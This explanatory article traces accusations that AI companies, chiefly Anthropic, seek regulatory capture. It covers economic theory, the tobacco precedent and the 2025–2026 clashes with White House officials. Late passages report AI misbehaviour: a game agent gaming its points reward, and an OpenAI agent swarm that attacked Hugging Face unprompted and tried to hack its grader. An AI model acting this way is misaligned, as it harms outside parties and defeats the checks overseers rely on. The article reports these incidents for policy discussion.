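# Political pressure on AI companies that call for regulation, and the charge of regulatory capture

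## What is regulatory capture, and why would a company ask to be regulated?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry's own efforts lead a regulator or a rule to serve that industry instead of the public. Economists and political scientists developed the idea by studying railroads, airlines and trucking. Since 2023, critics including senior US officials have applied it to several companies that build advanced AI systems. These companies have asked governments to regulate them, and the critics say they want rules that would shut out competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused one of these companies, Anthropic, of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner quoted the line with approval. Some on the left are suspicious too. In *The New Republic*, Timothy Noah's *There's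 a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (2026) calls for regulation but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is led by chief executive Dario Amodei. Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI also train large models. These companies are usually called frontier developers, meaning companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, though each law defines the category differently.

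The rules in dispute are mostly of four kinds. Licensing would require a company to get the government's permission before it trains or releases a model. The jibe in Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (2026) compares this to the DMV, the state office that licenses American drivers. Transparency laws let a company release what it likes but require it to publish its safety plans or report serious incidents. Mandatory testing requires a company to check a model for dangerous abilities or let an outsider check. Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Preemption by itself puts no duty on any company, and its effect depends on whether Congress replaces the state laws with something stricter, something weaker or nothing.

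### How a rule can pay

The modern theory begins with George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation*, published in 1971. Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, proposed that industries usually seek regulation for their own benefit, whereas a common view, then as now, was that governments regulate to protect the public. A firm cannot compel people on its own, but with political influence it can use the state's power to do so. It may ask for a cash subsidy, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitute products (butter producers would like the state to suppress margarine) or price-fixing.

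Control over entry is often worth more to an industry than cash. American oil refiners obtained import quotas, which cost the country $5 billion or more a year in higher prices, rather than a subsidy that would have cost less, because they would have had to share a subsidy with every newcomer to refining. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed US airlines, had not admitted a new trunk carrier since Congress set it up in 1938. Voters tolerate this because a few firms with a lot at stake can organise, lobby and follow the details, while millions of consumers who each lose a few dollars do not. Stigler took this explanation of voters' tolerance from the economist Mancur Olson, according to ProMarket (2021), a magazine on economics and politics.

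Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. According to a fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket, the article's best-known sentence, that industries as a rule acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit, claims too much. Elsewhere in the article, Stigler was more careful. He allowed for burdens that no industry wanted, such as special taxes on whiskey, and described how politics reduces what the biggest firms get. Under the oil quotas of 1959, the smallest refiners received 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest 3.8 percent, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. This is a reason not to assume that AI rules will favour the largest companies.

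Sam Peltzman, who extended Stigler's theory, argued that a rule can do good on balance and still favour large firms, a point that bears more directly on safety rules. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two of his examples. Drug makers have to prove that a new medicine is safe and effective, which an established company can afford far more easily than a small innovator can. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their costs led many smaller banks to leave the business.

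A company can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule also raises its competitors' costs. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) gave what has become the standard explanation. When production becomes more expensive for competitors, they produce less, the price goes up, and the firm gains immediately, even if no rival goes out of business. This works better than selling below cost to weaken competitors, because a firm that does that loses money at once, and faster than its smaller victims do, in the hope of profits later. Salop and Scheffman list government regulations among the ways to raise rivals' costs, and remark that a mandatory product standard may exclude rivals while being "virtually costless" to the firm that wants it.

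Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small ones. A cost-raising measure pays the dominant firm if, at its existing output, the measure lifts the price by more than it lifts the firm's own average cost. That happens when

ΔMC ÷ [1 + ε ÷ ((1 − σ) × s)] > ΔAC

Here ΔMC is the rise in the small firms' marginal cost (the cost of making one more unit), ΔAC is the rise in the dominant firm's average cost, σ is the dominant firm's market share, and ε and s measure how strongly buyers and small firms respond to a change in price. Suppose the dominant firm has half the market, ε is 1 and s is 2. The bracket then equals 2, so the price rises by half the increase in the small firms' marginal cost. If the rule raises that cost by $4 a unit, the price rises by $2, and the dominant firm gains as long as its own average cost rises by less than $2.

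Safety rules often impose a fixed cost on each company, for lawyers, testers and paperwork, and add little or nothing to the cost of each unit sold. The model covers this case too, since a large enough rise in average cost makes some small firms leave and deters others from entering. A rule that raises every firm's costs equally can also raise the whole industry's profits, if barriers already keep newcomers out and customers have few alternatives. A company's argument that a rule would bind it too is therefore a weaker defence against the charge of capture than it sounds.

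### Bootleggers and Baptists

None of this explains why such rules so often have sincere moral support. Bruce Yandle went to work for the federal government in 1976 expecting to teach regulators some economics, and found that many already knew plenty. More surprisingly, people from the regulated industries sometimes feared that Yandle would succeed in removing costly rules. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists*, published in 1983, explained the pattern with a story about laws that close bars on Sunday. Baptists support these laws because they object to drinking, and bootleggers support them because they shut down legal competitors for a day.

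Sixteen years later, Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* argued more definitely that a durable rule needs both groups, because neither campaign money nor a moral case is enough alone. The groups differ over details. Bootleggers would support a ban on Sunday sales but never one on Sunday *drinking*, so the details of a rule reveal the commercial motive. Yandle's best example is the Clean Air Act of 1977, which made every new coal-fired power plant install expensive scrubbers whether or not it burned dirty coal. Most environmental groups and the eastern producers of high-sulphur coal celebrated, while the miners of cleaner western coal lost their advantage. Yandle looked for clues such as easier terms for existing plants than for new ones, or a standard that prescribes a technology when it could have prescribed a result.

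In the AI dispute, one company may be both Baptist and bootlegger, supporting regulation out of moral concern and for profit, which makes the two motives harder to tell apart. Yandle described something similar in the lobbying over the Kyoto climate agreement, where the bootleggers appeared "in Baptist costumes". The phrase implies that the moral concern is only a pretence, which critics of an AI company would have to show.

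### Philip Morris asks for the FDA

American tobacco law shows how complicated a company's motives for seeking regulation can be. In the 1990s the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed authority over cigarettes, and Philip Morris fought the claim up to the Supreme Court. But in February 2000, a month before the Court ruled against the agency, the company decided to pursue FDA regulation. *Thank You for Regulating*, an article in the *Administrative Law Review* written before Congress acted, describes the confusion that followed. Some public-health advocates thought the company had changed its mind for legitimate reasons, while cynics saw self-interest. In 2009 Congress passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, a bill that the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation* (2009) described as offering the FDA "broad new statutory authority" over how companies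 make and market cigarettes.

The commercial case for the law was clear. Philip Morris had more than half the US market, and Reason's *The Long Wait for FDA-Approved Cancer Sticks* reports that its competitors opposed the law, complaining that it would strengthen the market leader's position. SourceWatch's *FDA regulation of tobacco legislation* reports that lobbyists for Altria, the parent company, circulated summaries of the 2007 version of the bill in Congress before its sponsors had introduced it. Philip Morris also needed to repair its reputation. *'Public enemy no. 1'*, a study of the tobacco industry's donations to AIDS organisations, reports that by 2000 the company's own research had found that it was one of the least trusted corporations in the country.

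Some public-health critics found the company's interests in the details of the Act, where Yandle would have advised looking. *Compromise or Capitulation?*, written when the Act was new, objected that it preempted state and local product standards. The paper also objected that the Act made the FDA weigh matters such as "technical achievability" before issuing a rule, which gave the industry grounds for years of lawsuits. Cigarette companies did sue, but over a different provision, which called for large pictorial warnings on cigarette packs. They sued on free-speech grounds, and an appeals court struck down the first set of warnings in 2012. The FDA issued a second set in 2020, and the companies were still winning postponements in December 2022, as *Support for pictorial health warning labels on cigarette packages* recounts.

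Still, the FDA gained a power that the Supreme Court had said it did not have, over a product that kills its users, and public-health groups had helped negotiate the bill. Philip Morris's interest in the law does not cancel that gain, and the gain does not show whether the company was sincere. Whether the public got a worse law than it would have without the company's involvement is still an open question, which neither the company's motives nor the law's benefits can settle.

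### Other reasons to want rules

A company may ask to be regulated because it believes its product is dangerous. Fortune reported that Amodei told CBS in November 2025 that he was "deeply uncomfortable with these decisions being made by a few companies", and gave this as one reason for favouring regulation. A critical article in The New Republic compares the AI companies' proposals to the climate pledges that oil companies made and then dropped, but concedes that Amodei, at least, may believe the warnings.

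Competition might explain why a company with such beliefs would ask for regulation instead of just being careful by itself. A developer that spends six months testing a model while others release theirs can lose customers and investors, and the risky models come out anyway. A rule that binds every developer removes this disadvantage. Companies cannot easily make the same arrangement privately, because an agreement among competitors to hold back products may break antitrust law. Zephyr Teachout, in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), notes that AI companies have asked for immunity from the laws against collusion, along with a regulator of their own and preemption of state laws. She reads these requests together as an attempt to escape the law. She may be right, but a company that honestly feared a race would also have reason to ask for immunity from collusion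 laws.

Preemption can also offer both convenience and advantage. Any company that sells nationwide would rather follow one federal rule than fifty state ones, if only to save on legal fees, and the federal rule can also free it from the strictest state's law. Yandle noticed that polluting industries preferred federal statutes to common law, the body of rules that judges build up case by case, for similarly mixed reasons. A federal standard is uniform and tends to burden new plants more than old ones, while common-law judges were unpredictable and actually shut polluters down. Without a statute, a company that harms someone may learn only in court what it should have done to avoid liability. A statute can say in advance how much care is enough, and a lenient one can stop courts from requiring more.

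A company can also profit from being trusted, as Philip Morris understood. People may be more willing to use a product if someone other than its maker has checked it. In August 2026 Amodei admitted that AI faces a crisis of trust, according to Fortune's *Tech regulation* page.

A mild law now may also prevent a harsh one later. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. Olney argued that the commission enforcing the Act satisfied the popular demand for supervision and would become "a sort of protection against hasty and crude legislation". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railroads captured their regulator, but Carpenter and Moss (2014) point out in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that it is evidence only of what one lawyer with a stake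 in the outcome expected the commission to do, not of what it did.

### Capturing a regulator and writing a law

The columnist Erick Erickson's *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), in The Alpena News, defines capture narrowly, as what happens when a company that cannot repeal a law takes control of the people who enforce it. The example is again the airlines and the Civil Aeronautics Board. By that definition, much of the AI dispute is not about capture, because the companies have largely been asking for new laws. Timothy Carney's *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (2026), a *Washington Examiner* column of 21 September, rejects the term for this reason. Carney argues that big business has no need to capture the regulations because it already has "custody, as the father of the regulations". He is still critical of the result, which the headline calls "regulatory robbery".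 Carney had taken a similar view of tobacco in the *Washington Examiner*'s *Obama teams with Philip Morris to beat 'tobacco industry'* (2009), which observed that President Obama was claiming victory over Big Tobacco with a bill that the largest tobacco company had championed for years.

Most of the accusers use "capture" for something Carney would call by another name. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* defines it as a dominant firm shaping the regulatory process until it protects incumbents instead of the public. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* blames ignorance as much as greed, because lawmakers who lack expertise turn to the firms they mean to regulate, and those firms end up writing the rules. Academic critics such as Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, apply the term to the AI industry as a whole. The standard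 academic definition supports the accusers' usage over Carney's. Carpenter and Moss, both of Harvard, define capture as the consistent or repeated direction of regulation, "in law or application", away from the public interest and towards the industry's, by the industry's own intent and action, so a slanted statute counts. Stigler's classic examples, truck weight limits and occupational licences, were mostly the work of legislatures.

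Carney's distinction matters more when it comes to evidence. Daniel Carpenter, in an essay for ProMarket, suggests measuring the capture of an existing agency by how far it has drifted from the statute Congress gave it. A new law can't be tested this way, because the law under suspicion is the one that would set the standard, so the accuser has to say independently what a good law would contain. Altman, for example, has called for an American-led international body to set standards for AI safety testing. A commentary on the Economic Security Project's website grants the sceptics that "the CEO proposing the referee also owns a team", but supports the idea anyway. That seems largely reasonable. Whether such a body would be biased depends mostly on who appoints it and what it may examine, and who first suggested it is poor evidence on either point.

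### Carpenter's test

Carpenter and Moss require three things of anyone who alleges capture. The accuser has to define the public interest at stake, specifically enough that someone else could show the definition to be wrong. The accuser then has to show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's. Finally, the accuser has to show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Showing that the industry had a motive or that some firms benefited is not enough.

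The standard for proving capture is high for good reason. The economist Roger Noll warned that every regulation moves money from some people to others, so an investigator who looks for winners will always find them. Few studies have ruled out the possibility that the industry and the public wanted the same thing, according to *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2013). Participants who failed to get their way were also more likely to call the process captured, according to *Regulatory Capture's Self-Serving Application* (Yackee, 2022), which examined 41 FDA regulations and guidance documents. Carpenter and Moss consider the Civil Aeronautics Board the American case that comes closest to meeting all three requirements, but even there, proof that the airlines' own efforts produced the board's decisions "remains elusive".

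This test is so strict that it will miss some real capture, as Carpenter and Moss concede, because companies rarely write down that they mean to profit at the public's expense. If a bill never passed, an accuser can show at most an attempt at capture. Even when capture is shown, the rule does not always need to be scrapped. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak when industry influence has made a rule worse but the public is still better off with it than without it, and strong when the public would be better off with no rule or an entirely new one. If the critics of the tobacco Act were right about its details, it was probably a case of weak capture.

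The definition also covers companies that want fewer rules. Carpenter and Moss call it corrosive capture when an industry gets regulation weakened or removed against the public interest, and they think much of the plausible capture of recent decades took this form. It often happened through preemption, as when two federal banking agencies overrode state mortgage laws in the 1990s and early 2000s for the institutions they supervised. An AI company or investor that lobbies to block state safety laws is therefore as open to the charge as one that lobbies to pass them. The sections below apply the same three requirements to both.

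## How did US officials come to accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture?

OpenAI faced the accusation before Anthropic did, over its licensing proposal. On 16 May 2023 Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that Congress should set up an agency to license AI systems above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke the licence of a developer that broke its safety standards. He also asked the senators not to slow down small companies or open-source developers, who publish their models for others to run and modify. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside Altman and also favoured an agency, warned that regulatory capture could lead to rules so burdensome that only big companies could comply, with no real safety benefit.

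In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's story to AI in an essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. His Baptists sincerely believed that AI might destroy humanity, and his bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if the government protected a cartel of approved suppliers from start-ups and open source. In October Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who had co-founded Google's main AI research group, told the Australian Financial Review that some large companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source models. The same month Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on X that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, were attempting to capture the regulation of the AI industry. This was two years before any White House official made that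 accusation against Amodei.

A licence is the control over entry that Stigler described, so it was reasonable to worry about its effects. The critics had much less evidence that the companies intended to shut out competitors. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. But so had Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google, and Yoshua Bengio, a university professor, and neither had a market position to protect. The critics had commercial interests too. Meta was giving away its Llama models, which a licensing agency might have stopped, and Andreessen and Ng both financed start-ups.

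Congress passed no licensing law, and OpenAI became less supportive of one. In May 2025, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring developers to get government approval before releasing a model would be "disastrous". That left Anthropic as the large developer most visibly at odds with the new administration over regulation.

### Vance on incumbents

JD Vance, a former venture capitalist, took up the argument as a Republican senator for Ohio. At a Commerce Committee hearing in July 2024, he said that the chief executives who came to Congress to warn of AI's terrible dangers often ran companies that already had an advantage in AI. He worried that a law passed under pressure from those companies would serve them rather than American consumers.

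Vance repeated the point as vice president at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He said that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether the rule would benefit the public or the incumbent. That is a fair question, and Carpenter and Moss ask a similar one. Vance did not name a company on either occasion, or give an example of a rule that had benefited an incumbent instead of the public. In the same speech he promised that American AI would be free of ideological bias, a separate issue that his colleagues later combined with the complaint about incumbents. Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity.

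Another story had meanwhile made the idea of a cartel partisan. In December 2024 Andreessen said on the journalist Bari Weiss's podcast that Biden officials had warned his firm against funding AI start-ups, because the government planned to confine the technology to a few big companies under its control. According to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy site, Sacks later said that Anthropic had hired the officials behind this plan. Andreessen was an interested party recalling a private conversation, and his account of what officials said does not show that Anthropic asked for any of it.

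### The moratorium on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's tax and spending package, the One Big Beautiful Bill, with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The White House argued that fifty different sets of rules would cause chaos and slow innovation. Anthropic opposed the clause, while OpenAI and Google had pushed for it, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*.

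Anthropic's opposition became public on 30 May, when *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reported in Semafor that the company was lobbying members of Congress to vote against the bill. According to Albergotti's unnamed sources, officials had come to see Anthropic as an obstacle. At a White House meeting they complained about its hiring of Elizabeth Kelly and Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on AI policy under Biden, and about its adviser Ben Buchanan, who had helped design Biden's limits on chip exports. Buchanan had opposed the Trump administration's deal to let the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia buy hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. The officials were also annoyed by Amodei's prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Albergotti noted that Anthropic also employed policy staff from Republican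 offices.

Amodei argued against the moratorium in the *New York Times* on 5 June. The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* reports that he called the motives behind it understandable, since a patchwork of state laws could be a burden, but considered the clause "far too blunt an instrument". In a passage quoted by Quartz, he wrote that without a federal plan the country would get "the worst of both worlds", with the states unable to act and no national policy as a backstop. He asked Congress and the White House to write a transparency standard that would make frontier developers disclose how they test their models. He allowed that such a standard could replace the state laws, so Anthropic's objection was to preemption without a federal replacement.

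On 1 July the Senate struck the clause by 99 votes to 1, a margin that is hard to credit to one company. Albergotti had predicted a month earlier that Anthropic's lobbying would probably make little difference, because the clause already faced serious obstacles in Congress and the courts. The companies on the other side also had a stake in the outcome. No official accused OpenAI or Google of what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. But if the two companies wanted to keep states from regulating them, with no federal rule to take over, their lobbying could be called corrosive capture at least as plausibly as Anthropic's could be called ordinary capture.

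Sacks and his co-hosts on the All-In podcast were already making the case against Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who worries about AI risk and opposes Sacks, summarised one episode at length in *In Which I Make the Mistake of Fully Covering an Episode*. By his account, the hosts said that Anthropic's warnings coincided with key moments in its fundraising, stressed the Biden hires, and accused the company and its allies of seeking "global AI governance". They also connected Anthropic to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has paid for much of the research on AI safety, and to a supposed plan to leave advanced computing to two or three companies. Mowshowitz replied that the latest warnings came just after the company had closed a funding round, and that it had mostly played down the gravest risks in public. When Barack Obama shared a report about job losses from AI, Sacks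 wrote on X that Obama was taking part in "an influence operation" organised by effective altruist billionaires.

The next disagreement was over SB 53, a California bill that required leading developers to publish their safety practices. Anthropic endorsed it on 8 September, arguing that without such a law, competition would give developers growing reasons to cut back on safety and disclosure. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill at the end of the month.

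### Jack Clark's essay

On 13 October 2025, Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder and its head of policy, published the essay that set off the public quarrel. *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025) is the text of a talk he had given at a conference in Berkeley. It compares humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds clothes on a chair, but people who look closely at AI find "a real and mysterious creature". Clark said that some people were spending tremendous sums to persuade the public that AI was only a tool.

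Clark gave several reasons for this view. For ten years, larger systems built with more computing power had kept gaining new abilities, and he saw no technical obstacle ahead. Developers could not fully explain what they had made, because a model is "more akin to something grown than something made". Anthropic's tests of its newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had found a jump in signs of situational awareness, meaning behaviour that suggests a model can tell what it is and what situation it is in. He also recalled that in 2016, when he and Amodei worked at OpenAI, they had trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. It learned to keep circling the same few targets, crashing and catching fire, without finishing the race. Clark thought that today's language models posed the same problem, since their training also rewards a rough stand-in for what people want. Finally,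 AI had begun to write useful parts of the software behind its successors, although he said that this was not yet self-improving AI.

The essay's policy proposals were modest compared with its imagery. Clark wanted AI companies to spend more time listening to labour groups, religious leaders and the public. He also invited people to force the companies to disclose economic data for those worried about jobs, monitoring results for those worried about children, and details of misbehaving systems. He did not propose licensing or endorse any bill. In the most political passage, he wrote that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things" and that a crisis would surely come. He concluded that the country should have transparency rules in place before then, though a suspicious reader could take the passage as a plan to exploit public fear.

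### Sacks's post and the replies

Sacks replied on X on Tuesday 14 October with a two-sentence post, which *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quoted that day. The first sentence was the accusation of a capture strategy quoted at the start of this account. In the second, he called Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

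Clark replied in a conciliatory thread, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *AI #138 Part 2* (2025). He wrote that Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers, and that working with the start-ups among them had taught it that simple rules would help everyone, particularly if a threshold protected small companies. He compared transparency to the labels on food and medicine. He preferred a federal rule, but said Anthropic had backed SB 53 because the law was light and would produce evidence for a national one. He also warned that having no rules now might lead to harsh ones later, as he believed had happened to nuclear power. Olney had made the same argument to the railroads in private. Clark told Bloomberg that he found the attack "perplexing" because Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

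On 15 October, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025), a Bloomberg column, described the post as the latest sign of a frustration that had been building for months. Sacks objected a day or so later in a second post, and the fullest account of it is in *OpenAI aligns with Trump while Anthropic fights regulation* (Hamid). Sacks denied that the government was targeting Anthropic and pointed out that the White House had recently approved Claude for sale to every branch of government. He wrote that Anthropic should not "whine to the media" when officials had only expressed a policy disagreement, and that it had chosen to present itself as "a foe of the Trump administration". As examples, he cited Amodei's comparison of Trump to a "feudal warlord", Amodei's endorsement of Kamala Harris in 2024, the company's published criticism of the moratorium and of chip-export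 policy, and the Biden hires.

A second White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, made a broader complaint, accusing an "AI safety industrial complex" of using its influence in California to write law for the whole country. He also asked why safety organisations employed so few people who thought the danger was small, and how often those organisations talked to people who use AI in ordinary work. These were better questions than Sacks had asked, and Mowshowitz thought some of them deserved an answer, though he disagreed with much of the rest of what Krishnan said.

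Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, defended Anthropic about a week after Sacks's first post. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and also listed Microsoft, Google and OpenAI among the companies trying to deploy AI safely. He disclosed that his venture firm, Greylock, had invested in Anthropic. Sacks called Hoffman "the leading funder of lawfare and dirty tricks against President Trump" without addressing his defence of Anthropic. Elon Musk endorsed Sacks's reply with one word. Musk also had a stake, since Hoffman had left xAI off his list of responsible developers.

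### Amodei's statement of 21 October

On 21 October, Amodei published his own answer, *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), to correct "inaccurate claims" about the company's positions. It did not mention Sacks and quoted Vance with approval. Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025) called the statement damage control but noted that the company's positions had not changed.

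Amodei started with Anthropic's work for the government. In July the Defense Department, since renamed the Department of War, had given Anthropic a two-year agreement worth $200 million. The company also offered Claude to federal agencies for one dollar, and Claude ran on classified networks and at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. This work showed that Anthropic was willing to supply the government, but not that it was especially favoured or loyal, because OpenAI, Google and xAI had received similar defence agreements.

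Amodei then listed points of agreement on policy. He said that Anthropic had praised Trump's AI Action Plan and supported more energy production, that he had attended an energy summit with the president in Pennsylvania, and that other executives had joined White House events on health care and education. The claim about the Action Plan is accurate but selective, because Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed the plan's support for infrastructure and safety testing but added that strict export controls and transparency standards were still needed. On staffing, Amodei answered that Anthropic hired from both parties, as every major AI company did, and that its advisory council included senior former Trump officials.

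Amodei said the moratorium was the only amendment in the One Big Beautiful Bill that Anthropic had opposed, and cited the 99–1 vote. He said Anthropic preferred a single federal standard and had proposed one months before, but had supported SB 53 because AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. He also said SB 53 exempted any company with annual revenue below $500 million. Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. Amodei somewhat overstated its reach, because although the law's heaviest duties apply only above that threshold, any developer that trains a model with enough computing power has to publish some information and report serious incidents.

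Amodei answered the charge that Anthropic was harming start-ups by saying that it sold to tens of thousands of them and would be damaging its own customers. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a company could want many start-ups as customers building apps on Claude and still want no rivals training competing models. The revenue threshold is better evidence against the charge, because it spares potential rivals a cost.

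The rest of the statement concerned China and political bias. Amodei argued that selling advanced chips to China threatened American leadership far more than a state law did. He claimed that Anthropic was the only frontier developer to refuse its services to companies under Chinese control, and that it gave up significant revenue by doing so. He also denied that Claude was unusually left-wing, citing a study by the conservative Manhattan Institute that found it less biased than most competitors' models, and a Stanford study of users' perceptions that gave no reason to single it out. 404 Media focused on this denial in its headline, *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. Bias is unrelated to regulatory capture, but the accusers had combined the two charges since the summer, so Amodei answered both.

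### What Sacks alleged, and his evidence

Sacks's two sentences contain four claims, about Anthropic's motive, its method, its responsibility for state laws and the harm to start-ups. The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others.

As evidence of motive, Sacks and his co-hosts had cited the timing of the fundraising and the Biden hires. The follow-up post added the endorsement of Harris and the published criticism. Most of this shows that Anthropic's leaders disliked Trump and disagreed with some policies. It is weak evidence that they sought commercial advantage, and arguably evidence against it, because a company that hoped to control its regulators would not usually antagonise them. Albergotti suggested, however, that antagonising the White House could help Anthropic recruit researchers and leave it well placed under a later president.

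People who knew the company tended to think it sincere. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon, and who had no commercial reason to help a rival, wrote that its sincerity was obvious. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, reached the same view of Clark and Amodei after years of "weighing corporate BS". But Anthropic could be both Baptist and bootlegger, sincere about the danger while standing to gain from regulation. Albergotti also quoted Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, who accepted that Anthropic's employees were worried but called the company hypocritical for profiting from how it framed the danger while building the technology. Keith Rabois, an investor, argued more bluntly that if Anthropic believed its own warnings, it could shut down first and lobby afterwards.

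Sacks alleged that Anthropic was pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering. Clark's essay was certainly written to alarm, but to support the charge, Sacks needed to show that Clark exaggerated or did not believe what he wrote, and he showed neither. Amodei's prediction about white-collar jobs is more open to the charge. Even Mowshowitz thought it too aggressive, though he was confident that Amodei meant it.

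The claim that Anthropic is principally responsible for the state laws is the easiest to check, and the weakest. By Albergotti's count, state legislatures had considered some 600 AI bills in 2024 and enacted about 100 before Anthropic endorsed SB 53. Mowshowitz could recall no other state bill that the company had fully endorsed, and pointed out that it had asked for amendments to soften SB 1047, California's earlier and stricter safety bill. He also reported that Sacks had praised SB 53 only a week earlier as a possible model for national law. Anthropic did help keep the states free to legislate by opposing the moratorium, so it might be called partly responsible, but not principally responsible.

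Sacks named no company that a state law had hurt and gave no estimate of the cost. His claim that these laws damage start-ups is therefore unproved, though not refuted, and the effects of the rules need separate examination. Under Carpenter and Moss's three requirements, Sacks asserted a harm to the public without defining it, did not show that any law had moved towards Anthropic's interests, and relied mainly on the company's politics as evidence of intent.

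### Sacks's own interests and the end of 2025

Critics soon turned the charge on Sacks. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) asked whether it was hypocritical for him to complain of capture when he and others on the White House AI team came from wealthy technology firms. It also asked whether it was hypocritical for Anthropic to preach fear while raising billions to build AI. Sacks had co-founded the venture firm Craft Ventures and kept his ties to it while in government. Gizmodo pointed to Craft's investment in Vultron, an AI start-up that serves government contractors, and to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren about the days he had worked. As a special government employee, Sacks could keep outside jobs but could serve no more than 130 days a year.

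At the end of November, the *New York Times* counted 708 remaining technology investments in Sacks's financial disclosures, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. White House ethics waivers had allowed him to work on policy that might affect these investments. His spokeswoman said the claim that he had a conflict of interest was false. She said that he had followed the rules, that government ethics officials had told him which kinds of AI holdings to sell, and that the job had cost him money. Sacks dismissed the article as having no substance. By the standard applied to Anthropic above, the holdings establish only a motive, since Sacks also stood to gain or lose from the rules he was arguing about.

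The accusation continued after the October exchange. In November, Anthropic reported that Chinese state-backed hackers had used Claude to automate much of an espionage campaign, and Democratic senator Chris Murphy responded by calling for urgent regulation. LeCun told Murphy that people who wanted regulatory capture were manipulating him, and that they aimed to regulate open-source models out of existence. Anthropic also kept trying to answer the complaint about bias, publishing a test that month on which Claude scored 94 percent for political even-handedness (Fortune, 2025).

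On 11 December Trump signed an executive order that did part of what the failed moratorium was meant to do. It directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and assigned Sacks to help draft a federal law to preempt them. Sacks left his post in the spring of 2026, and Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported in May that he had recently moved to the president's council of science and technology advisers.

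## How did Washington respond when several AI chiefs asked for restraint in 2026?

The administration's quarrel over safety rules was mostly with Anthropic in 2025, but by September 2026 it had spread to much of the industry. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* that 1,134 employees of AI labs signed a July letter urging the government to create ways of controlling how fast AI advances. In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist said that no lab had solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend, well enough to keep scaling up at full speed. Amodei published his essay a few days later.

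### What Amodei asked for

On Saturday 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers had to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. Under his proposal, companies could keep training models but would take enough time to align and safeguard each one, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

Two things had changed Amodei's mind. The first was that since about the summer, AI had been helping to build its own successors much faster than before. He feared that this process, called recursive self-improvement, could become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. Only a year earlier, Clark had written that AI was not yet improving itself. The second was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, another AI company.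 By Amodei's account, nobody had asked the agents to attack these targets, which had nothing to do with their task, and the agents also tried to hack the system that graded their work. The damage was small, but he worried that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. People will be able to judge this forecast by September 2027.

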